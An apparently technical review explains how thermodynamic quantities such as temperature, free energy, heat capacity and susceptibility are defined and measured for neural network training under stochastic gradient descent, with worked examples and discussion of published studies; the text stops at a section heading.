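# Free energy, heat capacity, susceptibility and temperature as measurements of neural network training

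## What temperature, free energy, heat capacity and susceptibility mean for a network

Thermodynamics uses a few quantities, including temperature, energy, entropy and free energy, to describe systems with too many parts to follow individually, such as a gas. A neural network in training also has too many parts to follow, and since the 1980s physicists, and later machine-learning researchers, have applied these quantities to it. In some studies the borrowed quantity obeys the same equations as in physics, while in others it shares little more than the name.

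A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training loss L(w) measures how far the network's outputs, with weights w, are from the desired outputs on a set of examples. In *Neural Networks*, a review of the physics literature, Horner and Kühn (1996) write the loss as a sum of squared errors and describe training by gradient descent, in which each step changes every weight in proportion to minus the slope of the loss along that weight. The constant of proportionality is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples. The batch size is the number of examples in the batch, and a smaller batch gives a noisier estimate. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step.

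When SGD runs with a fixed learning rate, the loss often falls to a plateau while the weights keep jittering. Training has reached a stationary state once the statistics of the weights stop changing. The jitter resembles thermal motion, and gradient noise is usually proposed as the source of a temperature.

### The Gibbs distribution and the two fluctuation formulas

A physical system in contact with large surroundings at temperature T (a heat bath) occupies a state of energy E with probability exp(−E/T)/Z. This is the Gibbs distribution, in units where Boltzmann's constant equals 1. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all states, or the integral if the states are continuous, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nearly all the probability is on the lowest energies when T is low, and it spreads to higher energies as T rises.

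For a network the commonest choice takes the weights w as the state and the training loss L(w) as the energy. The other quantities then follow:

- U, the average energy, is the mean of L over the distribution.
- S, the entropy, is the mean of −log p(w), and grows as the distribution spreads.
- F = U − TS is the free energy, which for a Gibbs distribution equals −T log Z.
- C = dU/dT is the heat capacity, the rate at which average energy rises with temperature.
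- χ = d⟨M⟩/dh is the susceptibility of a quantity M, where ⟨M⟩ is its average and a push of strength h replaces the energy E by E − hM.

Among all distributions over the same states, the Gibbs distribution at temperature T has the lowest U − TS. At T = 0, minimizing this quantity means minimizing only the loss. As T rises, a broad spread of weights matters more relative to a low loss.

Both response quantities can also be read off from fluctuations. Write β for 1/T. Differentiating log Z once with respect to β gives −U, and differentiating again gives Var(E), so dU/dβ = −Var(E). Since dβ/dT = −1/T², it follows that

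C = Var(E)/T².

The same steps with h in place of β give

χ = Var(M)/T.

If the push acts on one quantity and the observer measures another, a covariance replaces the variance. The left side of each formula describes the effect of raising the temperature or pushing, and the right side can be computed from a record of how the undisturbed system fluctuates. Such equations are called fluctuation-dissipation relations, and they are why so many papers on neural networks report a variance and call it a heat capacity or a susceptibility.

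### A worked example: ten directions at T = 0.02

Near a minimum, a smooth loss is usually approximately quadratic. Take L = ½(k₁w₁² + … + k₁₀w₁₀²), where k₁ to k₁₀ are the curvatures in ten directions in weight space, and suppose the weights follow a Gibbs distribution at T = 0.02. Each weight is then an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance T/k. The weights vary less in steeper directions, which exactly cancels the effect of curvature on the loss, so each direction contributes T/2 = 0.01 to the average loss and T²/2 = 0.0002 to its variance. Summing over the ten directions gives U = 0.1 and Var(E) = 0.002. The fluctuation formula then gives C = 0.002/0.0004 = 5. Differentiating U = 10 × T/2 with respect to T gives the same value.

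Subtracting hw from the loss pushes the weight w along a direction of curvature 4. The minimum moves to w = h/4, so the susceptibility χ is 0.25. At temperature 0.02, the variance of w is 0.02/4 = 0.005, and dividing this by the temperature also gives 0.25.

Entropy and free energy do depend on the curvatures. If all ten curvatures equal 4, S is about −12.3 and F about 0.35; if all ten equal 1, S is about −5.4 and F about 0.21. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and measuring the weights in other units shifts it by a constant, but differences in S stay the same. When T rises, U grows at a rate of 5 and S at a rate of 5/T = 250, so dU/dS equals the temperature, 0.02.

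The heat capacity in this example is half the number of directions, a rule physicists call equipartition. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, found its counterpart in Bayesian statistics, where a probability distribution over parameters expresses what the data leave uncertain. They identify the inverse temperature with the number of observations N and obtain a "learning capacity" of K/2 for a regular model with K parameters. A model is singular when different parameter values produce the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. Its learning capacity is then lower and equals half the learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the permitted loss falls (on their scale it equals K for a regular model). Their small example is a mixture of two exponential decays with three free parameters.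 From 100 observations, they computed a learning capacity of 1.5 far from the singularity, equal to K/2, and 0.61 at the singularity, where the model behaves almost as if it had one parameter.

A heat capacity of 5 therefore means about ten directions that behave like the sides of a bowl, not necessarily ten weights. Temperature can also be defined in more than one way. LaMont and Wiggins note that the statistician Sumio Watanabe defines it through a power applied to the likelihood, instead of through the sample size. The two definitions have similar properties for large samples, but U becomes the model's error in predicting a new observation only when temperature is defined through the sample size.

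### When a variance is a heat capacity or a susceptibility

Everything above relied on the distribution being Gibbs and on T being known. If T were unknown, the variance of 0.002 would not determine the heat capacity, which would be 20 at T = 0.01 but 1.25 at T = 0.04.

Without the Gibbs form, the errors are subtler, and the average loss does not reveal them. Suppose the noise is uneven, so that five directions of the bowl fluctuate as if at temperature 0.01 and the other five as if at 0.03. The average loss is still 0.1, and the temperature inferred from it is still 0.02. But the variance of the loss is now 0.0025, so the heat capacity formula gives 6.25, even though scaling all the noise together still changes U at a rate of 5 per unit of inferred temperature. The error in the susceptibility is larger. In a direction of curvature 4, variance over temperature gives 0.125 if the direction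 is one of the quieter five and 0.375 if it is one of the noisier five, while an actual push moves the mean by 0.25 per unit strength in both cases.

Horner and Kühn state that if gradient descent includes noise that is uncorrelated in time and equally strong in every direction, the distribution of the weights converges to a Gibbs distribution with the training error as energy. The averages and fluctuations of any function of the weights then follow from the free energy. They add that the temperature T in this distribution measures only how random the dynamics is, not any ambient temperature. Ordinary SGD noise does not guarantee convergence to a Gibbs distribution.

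### Four ensembles

An ensemble is the set of states over which a study takes its averages and variances. Four are in use.

The most direct ensemble is the set of network states at successive moments of one run. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a fixed learning rate and batch size until the loss stabilized. They took the average training loss as U and estimated the entropy S from the distances between neighboring weight vectors in windows of 1,000. Their estimator gives S only up to a constant, which doesn't affect dU/dS.

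Weights can also come from a sampler built to produce a chosen distribution, usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). As *Patterning* (2026) explains, SGLD adds Gaussian noise to gradient descent to explore the distribution. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use it to sample weights near those of a single trained language model. Their target distribution has density proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), where n is a sample size, w* is the trained weights, and γ sets how strongly the sampler is held near w*. With the mean loss per example, L, as the energy, the temperature is 1/(nβ), which the experimenter sets. The push h is a small change in the mix of training data. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the same construction, but its h is a physical parameter of the data, which controls how likely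 lattice sites are to be occupied. In both cases, a covariance over the sampled weights gives the response, so the network doesn't have to be retrained on the altered data.

Other studies repeat the training and compare the finished or partly trained networks. To study grokking (generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training examples), Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, trained the same small network 30 times. They changed the initial weights and the data split for each run, and computed variances across the runs after each epoch (one pass through the training data). *Thermodynamic learning* (2026) also averages over many repetitions, but it stops each training run at a random late time so that the stopped networks sample a known stationary distribution. It assigns separate temperatures to the neurons, the inputs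 and the connections, and the whole system is at equilibrium in the ordinary sense only when all three are equal.

In the remaining design, the weights are fixed and the network's internal states or outputs vary, so the energy is no longer the training loss. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (2026) treats each unit of a trained network as a system with two levels separated by an energy h, and computes its heat capacity as h²p(1 − p)/T², where p is the probability of the upper state. This is Var(E)/T² for a single unit. If the two levels are equally weighted, the heat capacity approaches zero at both low and high temperature and never exceeds about 0.44, whereas the ten-direction bowl has a heat capacity of 5 at every temperature.

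These ensembles need not give the same number, even for one network, as the bowl shows. A single run takes 400 times as long to become independent of its starting point along a direction of curvature 0.01 as along one of curvature 4. A window long enough for the steep direction therefore captures only part of the fluctuation in the flat one, and the measured heat capacity is below 5. In the sampler, at nβ = 50 (T = 0.02), a tether of strength γ = 200 reduces the variance along the direction of curvature 4 from 0.005 to 0.0025, which halves the susceptibility.

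Estimates from repeated runs can be too high or too low. If each run has its own data split, each has its own lowest achievable loss. If those minima have a standard deviation of 0.04 across runs, the variance of the loss rises from 0.002 to 0.0036, which gives an apparent heat capacity of 9. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this mixture and compare the data split to quenched disorder, meaning randomness that stays fixed while the rest of the system moves. If the runs have no gradient noise, they all end at the exact bottom of the same bowl. The variance across them is then zero, even though a push still moves the bottom by 0.25 per unit strength.

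Reported values also differ between papers purely because of convention. Baker and colleagues divide the factor nβ out of their definition, so their susceptibility is a bare covariance, and the push in the example would have a susceptibility of 0.005 instead of 0.25. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) keeps the factor and reports β times the variance of an effective number of active hidden units. Chen and colleagues start from the textbook formulas for a Gibbs distribution and make three changes: they average over training seeds, drop the prefactors containing β, and use the variance of the loss alone instead of the variance of the loss plus the weight-decay term. They point out that omitting the prefactors does not change the exponents of power laws. However, it means that the size of their "heat capacity" cannot be compared with anyone else's.

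### Named, measured, tested, derived

How much a thermodynamic word tells the reader depends on what the researchers did to earn it.

Sometimes a quantity is named by analogy. Chen and colleagues treat the training epoch as inverse temperature. They argue that noise-free gradient descent near a minimum shrinks deviations by a factor exp(−τk) after a training time τ. This is formally like a quantum system evolving in imaginary time, where τ corresponds to the inverse temperature β. They call every entry in their dictionary an operational definition, not an identity, and they grant that trained models are not strictly equilibrium samples. The variance across 30 runs is a valid measurement, but interpreting it as a susceptibility relies on the analogy.

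A quantity measured by a stated procedure is easier to trust because others can repeat the procedure. Sadrtdinov and colleagues measure temperature this way, as dU/dS. They choose T at each learning rate so that the free energy U − TS is lowest at that learning rate, so the minimum is built in, as they acknowledge. They also find that such a T exists over a broad range of learning rates and rises steadily with the learning rate, neither of which the procedure guarantees. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* likewise acknowledges that its heat capacities assume the two-level picture. They therefore show where the units freeze but do not test that picture.

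Testing a quantity requires a relation that it could fail to satisfy. In the bowl, a weight variance of 0.005 at T = 0.02 predicts that a push of strength 0.01 will shift the mean weight by 0.0025, which an experimenter can check by applying the push. This check requires an independent value of T. If the experimenter instead calculates T by dividing the variance by the response, the relation holds automatically, whatever the noise, and a real test requires checking whether a second direction or a second observable gives the same T. The bowl with uneven noise would pass if the experimenter used only one direction, but would fail with two because they would give different values of T.

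Finally, the quantity may follow from assumptions that somebody has checked in the same system. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, compare training to an ideal gas and give a derivation that rests on four conditions. The network's output must not depend on the overall length of its weight vector, the gradient noise must be Gaussian, a continuous-time equation must approximate SGD well, and the noise must be equally strong in all directions along the sphere on which the weights move. Under these conditions, the stationary distribution is a Gibbs distribution with the training loss as energy and a temperature fixed by the learning rate, the noise strength and, in ordinary training, the weight decay. This result holds for any network that meets the conditions, but whether a particular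 trained network meets them has to be checked empirically.

### Three claims of invariance

Researchers also claim that some of these quantities hold steady, and they mean different things by it.

The simplest claim is that a number stays constant. The heat capacity of the bowl is 5 for any curvatures and at any temperature, but it changes with the number of directions or the shape of the loss. For example, ten directions in which the loss grows as the fourth power of the weight have a heat capacity of 2.5. Such a claim therefore has to name the details that can change without affecting the number, and we test it by varying those details and checking that the number stays the same.

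A relation between quantities can stay fixed while the quantities themselves change. The standard example is the ideal gas law, pV = RT. In their ideal-gas study, Sadrtdinov and colleagues set the pressure p equal to the weight decay and the volume V to half the squared length of the weight vector. The law then follows with R = (d − 1)/2, where d is the number of weights. At a fixed temperature, doubling the weight decay must halve the squared length. R grows with the size of the network, so the relation can hold across network sizes even when no single quantity stays the same. Horner and Kühn expect nearly deterministic relations between the training error, the generalization error and the amount of data per weight in large networks. Such a relation counts as evidence only if its terms are measured separately.

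The most ambitious claim is that different systems share an exponent. In the bowl, the typical spread of a weight grows as the square root of T. Greater curvature reduces the spread but leaves the exponent at 1/2, while a fourth-power loss has exponent 1/4, so losses can be classified by shape using the exponent. Near a continuous phase transition, physicists find a stronger pattern called universality, in which the exponents that govern heat capacity, susceptibility and the order parameter (the quantity whose average changes markedly at the transition) depend only on the dimension of space, the symmetry of the system and the range of its interactions. Chen and colleagues set out this theory and fit such exponents for one two-layer network on one family of arithmetic tasks. Even a good fit in a single architecture cannot establish universality, which would require the same exponents in networks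 that differ in their details.

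## Derivations: when gradient noise gives training a temperature

The fluctuation formulas for heat capacity and susceptibility require a Gibbs distribution and a known temperature. SGD provides both only under certain conditions, and much of the work since the basic derivation concerns gradient noise that does not meet them.

### From a noisy step to exp(−L/T)

One step of SGD changes the weights by

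Δw = −η∇L(w) − ηξ,

where η is the learning rate, ∇L is the slope of the loss over all the training data, and ξ is the error that comes from using only a batch. Assume that ξ averages zero, has variance σ² in every direction and is independent from one step to the next. Over n steps, few enough that the slope barely changes, the slope moves the weights by −nη∇L, while the noise spreads them with variance nη²σ² in each direction. Now measure time so that one step lasts η. Per unit of time, the weights drift by −∇L and gain variance ησ². When η is small, their path is close to a solution of the stochastic differential equation

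dw = −∇L dt + √(ησ²) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. A particle in a thick fluid at temperature T obeys the same equation with 2T in place of ησ², so

T = ησ²/2.

To find where the weights settle, imagine a great many runs and let ρ(w) be the density of their weights. The slope carries probability downhill, and the noise carries it from crowded regions to empty ones. Together they produce a probability current

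J = −ρ∇L − T∇ρ.

The density stops changing once the current J is zero everywhere, and solving J = 0 gives ρ proportional to exp(−L/T), the Gibbs distribution with the training loss as energy. The same equation implies that the free energy U − TS falls at a rate equal to the integral of |J|²/ρ until the current stops. Under these assumptions, SGD at a fixed learning rate therefore minimizes the free energy rather than the loss.

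With η = 0.01 and σ² = 4, the temperature is 0.02, as in the ten-direction bowl. Doubling the batch size halves σ² and therefore T. Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past steps to each new one, raises T. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows that near a minimum, momentum rescales the spread of the weights without changing its shape, and a typical momentum coefficient of 0.9 makes the temperature ten times as high.

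Papers differ by factors of two and four. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) uses T for ησ²/S, where σ² is the noise of a single example and S is the batch size, and prints the density as exp(−L/2T). However, the paper's stochastic equation leads to exp(−2L/T), which agrees with the result above. Both formulas scale the same way with η/S, but an absolute temperature taken from the printed one will be wrong by a factor of four.

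### Small steps, Gaussian noise and stationarity

On a quadratic loss the small-step assumption is unnecessary, because the discrete process has an exact solution. A weight with variance v along a direction of curvature k has variance (1 − ηk)²v + η²σ² after one more step. Setting the two equal gives

v = (T/k) / (1 − ηk/2).

Each direction therefore behaves as if its temperature were T/(1 − ηk/2). At η = 0.01, this is 2% above T for a curvature of 4 but twice T for a curvature of 100, so finite steps alone can give different directions different temperatures. At ηk = 2, the variance is infinite. Training often raises the largest curvature toward that limit, a behavior known as the edge of stability. The directions of highest curvature in a real network can therefore violate the assumption even if almost all the others satisfy it. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) tries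 to explain the edge of stability.

In the continuous equation, the learning rate η and the batch size S appear only as the ratio η/S, so multiplying both by the same factor should leave the learning curve unchanged. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by training VGG11, a convolutional image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, once with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 and once with both numbers five times as large. The learning curves nearly coincided. In another comparison, starting from batches of 50, scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size matched the original curve better than scaling it with the square root of the batch size. These results are good evidence for the continuous equation at those settings. They do not show that a temperature exists, because the equation contains the same ratio whatever the shape of the noise.

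The Gaussian assumption usually rests on the central limit theorem, and *Understanding Short-Range Memory Effects in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this argument needs a sufficiently large batch. Small steps help because the sum of many small independent errors is nearly Gaussian even if each one is not, provided their variance is finite. But the errors are usually not fully independent, because most training code shuffles the data and passes through it once per epoch. An example used in one batch cannot appear again until the next epoch, so the errors partly cancel.

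Stationarity is a stronger assumption when the distribution has to cover several bowls of the landscape than when it covers only one. Inside one bowl, a weight's starting point stops mattering after roughly 1/(ηk) steps. To reach a stationary distribution over several bowls, SGD has to cross the barriers between them many times, and Mandt and colleagues point out that the time to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier.

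If SGD could run that long, the Gibbs distribution would favor the flatter of two equally deep minima. For example, if one ten-dimensional bowl has curvature 4 in every direction and another has curvature 1, the flatter bowl has 1,024 times the effective volume. At T = 0.02, the sharper bowl must therefore be 0.14 deeper to be equally likely, which is the difference between the free energies of 0.35 and 0.21 found earlier for these bowls. Jastrzębski and colleagues use this argument to explain why noisier training favors wide minima, though they call its assumptions too restrictive to transfer directly to practical training.

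The integral of exp(−L/T) must also be finite. If the loss depends on two weights u and v only through their product, it is constant along an infinitely long curve, and the integral diverges at every temperature. Networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, have many such curves. Weight decay makes the integral finite by adding a term to the loss that grows with the weights. Fixing the length of the weight vector, as in the ideal-gas derivation by Sadrtdinov and colleagues, also makes it finite.

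### Two directions, two temperatures

The least realistic assumption is that the noise is equal in all directions. The slope tends to vary most between examples in directions where the loss is steep, so those directions receive the most noise. *Understanding Short-Range Memory Effects in Deep Neural Networks* describes the covariance of the gradients as approximately equal to the matrix of curvatures (the Hessian) late in training. Jastrzębski and colleagues assume the two are exactly equal in their main calculation.

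Suppose the noise variance equals the curvature in each direction, and take the loss L = ½(w₁² + 10w₂²) with η = 0.01. The formula T = ησ²/2 gives 0.005 in the flat direction and 0.05 in the steep one, so no single T fits both. The weights have the same variance, 0.005, in both directions, whereas under a Gibbs distribution the variance would be ten times smaller in the steep direction. As in the earlier bowl with uneven noise, the average loss alone doesn't reveal this mismatch. It implies T = 0.0275, at which the heat capacity formula gives 1.67 instead of the Gibbs value of 1.

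Mandt and colleagues treat the general case under four assumptions: Gaussian noise, a noise covariance C that stays constant near the minimum, a valid continuous equation, and a quadratic loss with curvature matrix A. The weights then have a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = ηC/S,

where C is the covariance for a single example. They describe C as playing the role of a "matrix-valued temperature", which is an accurate description of what has happened to T: one number has become a matrix. They compared the predicted Σ with the measured spread of SGD weights in a linear regression on wine quality, and the two matched closely. That supports the equation for a model whose loss really is quadratic, but a deep network's loss is not, and regression on a small data set is a mild test of the other three assumptions.

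Setting a separate learning rate for each direction can restore the single temperature. Mandt and colleagues prove that if the learning rate in each direction is inversely proportional to the noise there, the weights follow the Bayesian posterior, which is a Gibbs distribution with T = 1/N for N observations. In the example above, learning rates of 0.04 in the flat direction and 0.004 in the steep one would give T = 0.02 in both. A full correction requires inverting the noise covariance, a matrix with as many rows as the network has weights, which is impractical for large models.

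How closely noise follows curvature in practice is still unsettled. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, compared published relations numerically. Their results support a relation that depends on the learning rate, batch size, curvature and gradient covariance, and they conclude that the simpler relation of Jastrzębski and colleagues may not hold beyond its special case. So the values 0.005 and 0.05 illustrate what goes wrong when noise is uneven, but the exact proportionality behind them is also an assumption. A recent review chapter, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), derives an effective temperature proportional to η/S, and a Boltzmann distribution, only for special cases such as approximately isotropic noise.

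### An energy that is not the loss

Uneven noise does not rule out a free energy, but it changes what the energy is. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, start from the same stochastic equation with a general noise covariance. They put the learning rate and batch size into the temperature, T = η/2S, and leave the strength and shape of the noise out of it. They then write the stationary density as exp(−Φ/T), which defines an implicit potential Φ, and prove that SGD lowers the free energy

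F = ⟨Φ⟩ − TS,

where ⟨Φ⟩ is the average of Φ over the weights and the S after the minus sign is entropy, not batch size. The potential coincides with the loss, apart from a constant factor, only if the noise is isotropic. In the two-direction example T is 0.005 and Φ = ½(w₁² + w₂²), a perfectly round bowl, although the loss is ten times as steep in one direction as in the other.

The theorem doesn't depend on anything specific to neural networks. Because Φ comes from the logarithm of the stationary density, any diffusion that settles to such a density has a potential of this kind, and the free energy describes how its distance from that density shrinks over time. The result is useful because it compares Φ with L and shows that SGD can favor weights that do not minimize the loss. It gives no easy way to measure a temperature, since Φ is unknown until the stationary distribution is found.

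Chaudhari and Soatto also show that the probability current J need not be zero in a stationary state. The density stays constant as long as the flow into each region equals the flow out, so the weights can circulate forever. Physicists call a stationary state an equilibrium only when J = 0. A stationary state with circulation is therefore out of equilibrium, and an ordinary temperature does not describe it.

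Unequal noise alone does not cause circulation. In the example, J is zero because the noise is strongest along the direction in which the loss is steepest. If we rotate the noise axes by 45 degrees and keep the variances at 1 and 10, the equation of Mandt and colleagues still has a Gaussian solution, but the two weights are now correlated and J is not zero. The average flow runs around the minimum in ellipses, taking about 260 steps per turn. A single run would not trace these ellipses cleanly, because the noise blurs a weight's position over about 100 steps in the flat direction. Both curvature directions now contribute the same average loss, so each appears to have a temperature of 0.0275, and those two averages alone would not distinguish this state from thermal equilibrium.

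Chaudhari and Soatto measured the gradient noise in real networks with roughly 13,000 to 27,000 weights. The rank of its covariance, which is the number of independent directions that receive noise, was only 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights. Almost every direction therefore receives no noise from the batches, which is strong evidence against isotropy, at least in networks of this size. Their evidence for closed loops is weaker because it is indirect and comes from one very small network.

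### The river-valley model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, replace the general loss with one simple enough to solve. Earlier work had suggested that language models train in a landscape like a river valley, with steep walls across it and a gentle slope along it. The toy version has one fast weight x and one slow weight y:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x².

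Here c(y) is the height of the river bed and a(y) is the curvature of the walls. The fast weight bounces between the walls while the slow weight drifts downstream. Liu and colleagues call the second term the thermal loss, and compare splitting the loss into two parts to the first law of thermodynamics, in which a change in energy is work plus heat. They concede that the comparison is not yet quantitative.

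Their other thermodynamic terms translate as follows:

| Term | What it is in the toy model | Relation to the standard definition |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | the learning rate η, up to constants | ησ²/2 for SGD, so it also depends on the noise |
| Heat capacity | the slope of the thermal loss against η, equal to σ²/4 per direction for SGD | equals ½ per direction when T replaces η |
| Entropy | −(T/2) log a(y) | T times the part of the entropy that depends on curvature |
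| Conduction | the approach of the thermal loss to a new level after η drops | a relaxation at a rate of 2aη per step |

Their heat capacity is a derivative, as in the textbook definition, but it contains the noise strength, so doubling the batch size halves the heat capacity even though the number of directions is unchanged. It also does not involve the variance of the loss.

Several of the toy results are exact. For SGD on a quadratic wall with constant Gaussian noise, the stationary distribution is Gaussian, with the finite-step variance given above. Liu and colleagues identify equipartition with equal thermal loss in every direction, but this equality is only approximate, and it requires small aη and equal noise in every direction. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, a wall ten times as steep contributes ten times the loss. Liu and colleagues also derive similar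 formulas for signed gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each slope, but those formulas assume that the stationary distribution is Gaussian.

The conduction law concerns a sudden drop in the learning rate. The excess thermal loss then shrinks exponentially and never falls below its new stationary level, a behavior they compare to a hot object cooling against a cold one. The comparison is incomplete, as they explain, because the learning rate sets both the temperature and the speed of cooling. Too low a learning rate leaves the weights hot because they hardly move. The fastest possible cooling in a valley with one curvature therefore follows a compromise,

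η(t) = (η/2) / (1 + t/t_h), with t_h = 2/(aη),

where t counts steps from the start of the decay. The learning rate halves at once and afterwards declines as 1/t.

The valley walls also affect the slow weight. Averaged over the fast bouncing, the force along the river is the downhill slope of c(y) + (T/2) log a(y), the free energy of the valley at y. Where the valley narrows, the second term pushes the slow weight back upstream, a push that Liu and colleagues call an entropic force. Suppose the river bed drops by 0.01 per unit of y while the curvature of the walls grows as exp(y), with σ² = 4. The two forces cancel at a learning rate of 0.01. Any higher learning rate drives the slow weight upstream, even though the loss on the river bed falls downstream. This assumes the fast weight settles long before the slow one moves.

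In the language-model experiments, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on web text for 10,000 steps. They kept most of each run the same and lowered the learning rate over the last 1,000 steps to different final values, η. For larger η, the validation loss was close to 3.145 + 110η, matching the straight line the model predicts. Below about η = 0.00005 the loss rose again, which they attribute to cooling too fast for the weights to keep up. The linear fit supports the model over that range but does not establish a Gibbs distribution, since any noise whose thermal loss is proportional to the learning rate would produce the same line.

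From the slope of 110 and an estimate of the gradient noise, Liu and colleagues infer about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of the parameters. They fitted this number and did not compare it with a separate count. The calculation also assumes equal noise across these directions. It uses the formula for signed gradient descent without momentum, but the runs used Adam, an optimizer that averages past gradients and adjusts the step for each weight. Five million quadratic directions would have a heat capacity of 2.5 million under the standard definition, whereas Liu and colleagues define the model's heat capacity as the slope, 110.

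To look for entropic forces, Liu and colleagues trained with three different learning rates in the main phase, brought all three to the same final value, and compared runs whose learning rates added up to the same total. Without such forces, the losses should be equal. They were nearly equal, but slightly lower for the smaller rates, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the valley narrows slightly. These runs covered only early training, and calculating the force itself would have taken too much compute.

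The 1/t schedule has less support. In a test on a quadratic loss with injected noise and 10,000 directions of equal curvature, the best settings from a grid search matched the formula. When the curvatures ranged from 0.01 to 100, the flat directions cooled too slowly. In GPT-2-small, a higher learning rate before the decay gave a lower final loss, up to the rate at which training failed numerically, but those runs did not use the 1/t schedule.

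In the ideal-gas derivation, standard training with weight decay changes the length of the weight vector during training. The resulting temperature grows only as the square root of the learning rate, so temperature is not always proportional to the learning rate.

### Entropic forces from finite steps and symmetry

Ziyin and colleagues use the term entropic force for something else. They begin with the difference between a finite step and a smooth path. For a weight with ηk = 0.1, one step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by 0.9, but following the slope continuously for the same time multiplies it by 0.905. Adding (η/4)|∇ℓ|² to the loss ℓ of the batch corrects the continuous path, which then gives 0.900. Averaged over batches, the corrected loss is

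L + γ|w|² + (η/4)⟨|∇ℓ|²⟩,

where γ is the strength of the weight decay. They call the last term an effective entropy. It is not entropy in the standard sense, because it measures the size of the gradients at one set of weights, with no distribution over weights, and training makes it smaller.

The term matters most where the loss itself is constant. Take again a loss that depends on u and v only through their product, and let uv = 2. The gradient with respect to u is proportional to v, and the gradient with respect to v is proportional to u, so the penalty is proportional to u² + v². This sum is 16.25 at u = 4 and v = 0.5 but only 4 when the two weights are equal. SGD therefore drifts along the curve toward equal weights as long as the slope varies between batches. Ziyin and colleagues prove a general version for ReLU networks: at any local minimum of the corrected loss without weight decay,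 every layer has the same total squared gradient, averaged over batches. Weight decay pulls instead toward layers with equal total squared weights, so ordinary training ends somewhere between the two.

They present the balance as an equipartition theorem in which a layer's temperature is its total squared gradient. This corresponds only loosely to temperature in physics. If a layer of 1,000 weights and a layer of 10,000 weights have the same total squared gradient, the noise per weight is ten times as strong in the smaller layer. The formula T = ησ²/2 then gives the smaller layer ten times the temperature of the larger one. Perfect balance between layers of different sizes is therefore incompatible with the isotropic noise that the Gibbs derivation requires.

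The two entropic forces agree in one case, when the noise variance equals the curvature. The walls of the river valley and the noise in the gradient penalty then both push toward low curvature through the same term, η/4 times the curvature. If the noise is constant, the noise part of the penalty is also constant and exerts no force, but a narrowing valley still pushes the slow weight upstream.

Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits with labels generated by another network. The balance between layers and the balance between neurons both improved as the gradient penalty fell, and neither tracked the training loss. In ResNet18, a larger image classifier, the squared gradient rose when they first cut the learning rate, as expected if a high learning rate had been keeping it low. They argue that only the entropic loss can explain the rise. That seems too strong,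 because a lower temperature also favors sharper regions in the Gibbs picture, and gradients would grow there as well if noise grows with curvature. A second cut had little effect, which they attribute to the learning rate already being small.

The proofs require exact symmetries, though Ziyin and colleagues report qualitatively similar behavior in networks without them. The proofs also keep only the first-order term in η. In one run of a two-layer linear network, the curvature at first fell with the penalty, then rose while the penalty continued to fall. Late in the run both rose, which the first-order theory cannot explain. Ziyin and colleagues attribute this to higher-order terms that grow as the landscape sharpens.

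## Measurements on long runs at a fixed learning rate

Theorists disagree about what a very long run of SGD settles into. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, in *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a distribution that resembles the Gibbs distribution, with the learning rate as its temperature. *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* instead describes a stationary state with persistent currents. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, refer to a local steady state but add "if it exists". One group has approached the question by measurement in two studies, the free-energy study and the ideal-gas study. In both, they trained networks for a million steps or more at fixed settings and estimated the entropy of the weights from the trajectory.

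### Holding the effective learning rate fixed

Most image classifiers contain normalization layers, which rescale the network's signals. Doubling all the weights that feed such a layer leaves its output unchanged but halves the slope of the loss with respect to those weights. The angle by which one SGD step turns the weight vector therefore depends on the effective learning rate, η/r², where η is the learning rate and r is the length of the vector. If r changes during training, so does the effective learning rate, even when η is fixed.

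In the free-energy study, Sadrtdinov and colleagues prevented this drift by resetting the length to 1 after every step, which confined the weights to a sphere. They also froze the last layer, so that the output depended only on the direction of the trainable weights. Their main network was a ConvNet, a four-layer convolutional classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 in two widths. The 64-channel version can fit all 50,000 training examples, but the 8-channel version is too small to do so. They drew each batch of 128 examples independently at random, which avoided the correlations that come from shuffling. Each run lasted 1.6 million steps, and the learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 1.

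The average loss U is easy to compute. An accurate estimate of the entropy, however, would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of weights, d. Sadrtdinov and colleagues used an approximation instead. They took N = 1,000 weight vectors from a stretch of the run, joined each one to its 50 nearest neighbors, and added up the lengths of all the joining lines to get a total L_k. Up to a constant, the estimate is

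S = d log L_k − (d − 1) log N.

If every distance doubles, S rises by d log 2, which is correct for a distribution that doubles its width in all d directions.

### A temperature that minimizes the free energy by construction

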